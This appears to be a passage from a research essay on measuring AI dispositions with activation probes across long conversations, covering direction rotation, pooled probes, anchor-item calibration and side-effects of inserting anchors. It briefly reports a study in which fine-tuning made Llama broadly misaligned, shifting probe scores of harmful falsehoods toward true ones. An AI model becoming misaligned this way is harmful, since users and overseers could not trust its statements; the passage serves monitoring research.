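If researchers standardise the activations at each turn, as Laubrock did for each checkpoint, refitting can also hide a real change that affects every conversation equally. An AUROC calculated within each turn hides such a change too, because it compares conversations only with others at the same turn.

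A compromise is to fit one direction on all turns together. In *Seeing the Forest for the Trees*, Simhi, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) did this for agreement between two language models. The models start with opposing instructions, discuss a subjective choice for ten rounds, and choose an option at the end of each reply. The researchers also fitted a separate direction for each turn. Each direction was most similar to those of neighbouring turns, and the directions became more similar later in the conversation. They conclude that the representation shifts systematically, and they pool the turns to get a direction that works throughout.

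Neighbouring directions might resemble each other even without such a shift, because the same conversations supply the examples at successive turns, usually with the same topic and often with the same label. If conversations about money happen to end in agreement more often, the directions at turns 6 and 7 will both reflect this. Some turns may also have had very few examples, since the researchers required only five of each label. To test whether the shared conversations explain the resemblance, they could fit each turn's direction on different conversations, then compare the similarity between turns with the similarity between two directions fitted on separate halves of one turn's examples.

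In the example with the rotating disposition, a pooled direction halfway between (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) is about (0.89, 0.45). The score along it is about 4.5 at turn 1, rises to 5 halfway through the rotation, and returns to 4.5 at turn 15. The score is off by at most about a tenth, much less than with the frozen direction, but its rise and fall still have nothing to do with the disposition.

Pooling didn't give Simhi and colleagues reliable curves for single conversations. The score switched between rising and falling at 54 to 71% of turns, although a model changed its stated choice at most 2.5 times per conversation on average. Averages over many conversations were smoother. In these averages, the score approached the level of established agreement only gradually after a model changed its mind.

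The researchers interpret this as internal agreement lagging behind stated agreement, but it could also result from the training data. Those data include only turns before the first change of opinion, so the examples of agreement presumably come almost entirely from conversations that began in agreement. If the direction partly reflects how those conversations read, it would respond slowly when an argument ends in agreement.

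How much a direction rotates when context is added depends on the layer. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) measured the angle between a statement's truth vectors with and without a relevant passage before it. In four models, the vectors were nearly perpendicular in early layers and closest in the middle layers, but the angle never reached zero. Passages that contradicted the model's prior knowledge caused larger rotations than passages that agreed with it. Length may explain part of that difference, since the contradicting passages averaged 82 words and the agreeing ones 51.

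Reporting scores from both the original and refitted probes can show whether rotation affects a conclusion. When Sturgeon and colleagues fine-tuned Llama in a way that made it broadly misaligned, the truth direction rotated to a cosine similarity of about 0.58 with the original. The scores of harmful falsehoods moved towards those of true statements with the refitted probes, and the shift was equal or larger with the original probes, so the result didn't depend on how the researchers handled the rotation.

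### Anchor items

Anchor items are fixed questions with known answers that researchers ask at every turn. If the score for a known answer changes, the measurement has changed. With one anchor that should score low and one that should score high, researchers can put each turn on the same scale:

calibrated score = (score − low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

Suppose the low anchor in the rotation example has a strength of 0, the high anchor has a strength of 10, and both rotate with the disposition.

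| | Turn 1 | Turn 15, representation rotated | Turn 15, disposition fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low anchor | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| High anchor | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Conversation | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Calibrated score | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The frozen direction now gives different results for a rotation than for a real fall. Sturgeon and colleagues used the same scale to compare models, setting the average for known false statements to 0 and the average for known true statements to 1.

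Calibration works only if the anchors rotate with the property of interest. The general questions in Lampinen and colleagues' study were in effect anchors, and they stayed stable while the chakra questions reversed. A researcher who had asked only general questions, such as those about sound in a vacuum, would have missed the reversal. Better anchors would be questions about chakras that don't bear on the character's claims, such as whether the word "chakra" comes from Sanskrit. If those stayed stable while the contested questions reversed, the cause would more likely be the role than the topic.

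A model's answers to questions about itself can also be unstable. *ContextEcho* put 25 fixed questions to models at set points in long coding sessions. In the six models that drifted, answers to factual questions such as "What is your name?" drifted by an average of 0.09 on the judge's scale, while answers about preferences, such as a favourite book, drifted by 0.42.

Researchers usually have no correct value to compare a disposition score against. Nobody knows what a "desperate" score should be at turn 15, for example, so researchers need behaviour they can check. *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024) used such behaviour to test instruction-following. In one case, the researchers gave the model a system prompt to reply only in French, asked it a fixed question, such as what to do in London as a tourist, and used a program to measure how much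 of the answer was in French. Such a question can show that behaviour has changed, but it can't calibrate an activation score unless the researchers already know how the score relates to the behaviour.

Anchors can also disturb the conversation. *ContextEcho* found that a short inserted exchange largely restored a drifting model's usual manner, so a quiz question at every turn might suppress the drift it is supposed to help measure. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) found that adding a neutral clarification, which changed neither the task nor the right answer, lowered accuracy on multi-turn tasks by 4.43 percentage points. Extra turns don't always do harm. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) found that repeating earlier turns left accuracy about the same, but an anchor isn't much like a repeated turn because it usually changes the subject.

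The simplest solution is to ask the anchor in a copy of the conversation and then discard the copy. Later activations in the original can't depend on a question that was never part of it. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, took similar readings of models' beliefs as evidence accumulated. In one task, the model saw a series of coin flips and had to predict the next one after each flip. With every bias of the coin equally likely at the start, the right probability of heads is

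(1 + number of heads so far) / (2 + number of flips so far)

After three heads and one tail, the anchor's known answer is 4/6, or about 0.67. This answer can therefore change from turn to turn, as long as researchers can calculate it. Samanta and colleagues also rotated the order of the answer options, because models tend to choose options in certain positions more often.

The anchor question can affect its own reading even in a discarded copy of the conversation. Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that asking a question may change the role the model is playing. A model that has been speaking as a god might return to its usual role when someone asks a science question, and the anchor would then calibrate the wrong state. To check, researchers could make two copies of the conversation at the same turn, ask a contested question directly in one, and ask it after the anchor in the other. If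 the contested question's margin differs between the copies, the anchor has changed the state it was supposed to calibrate.
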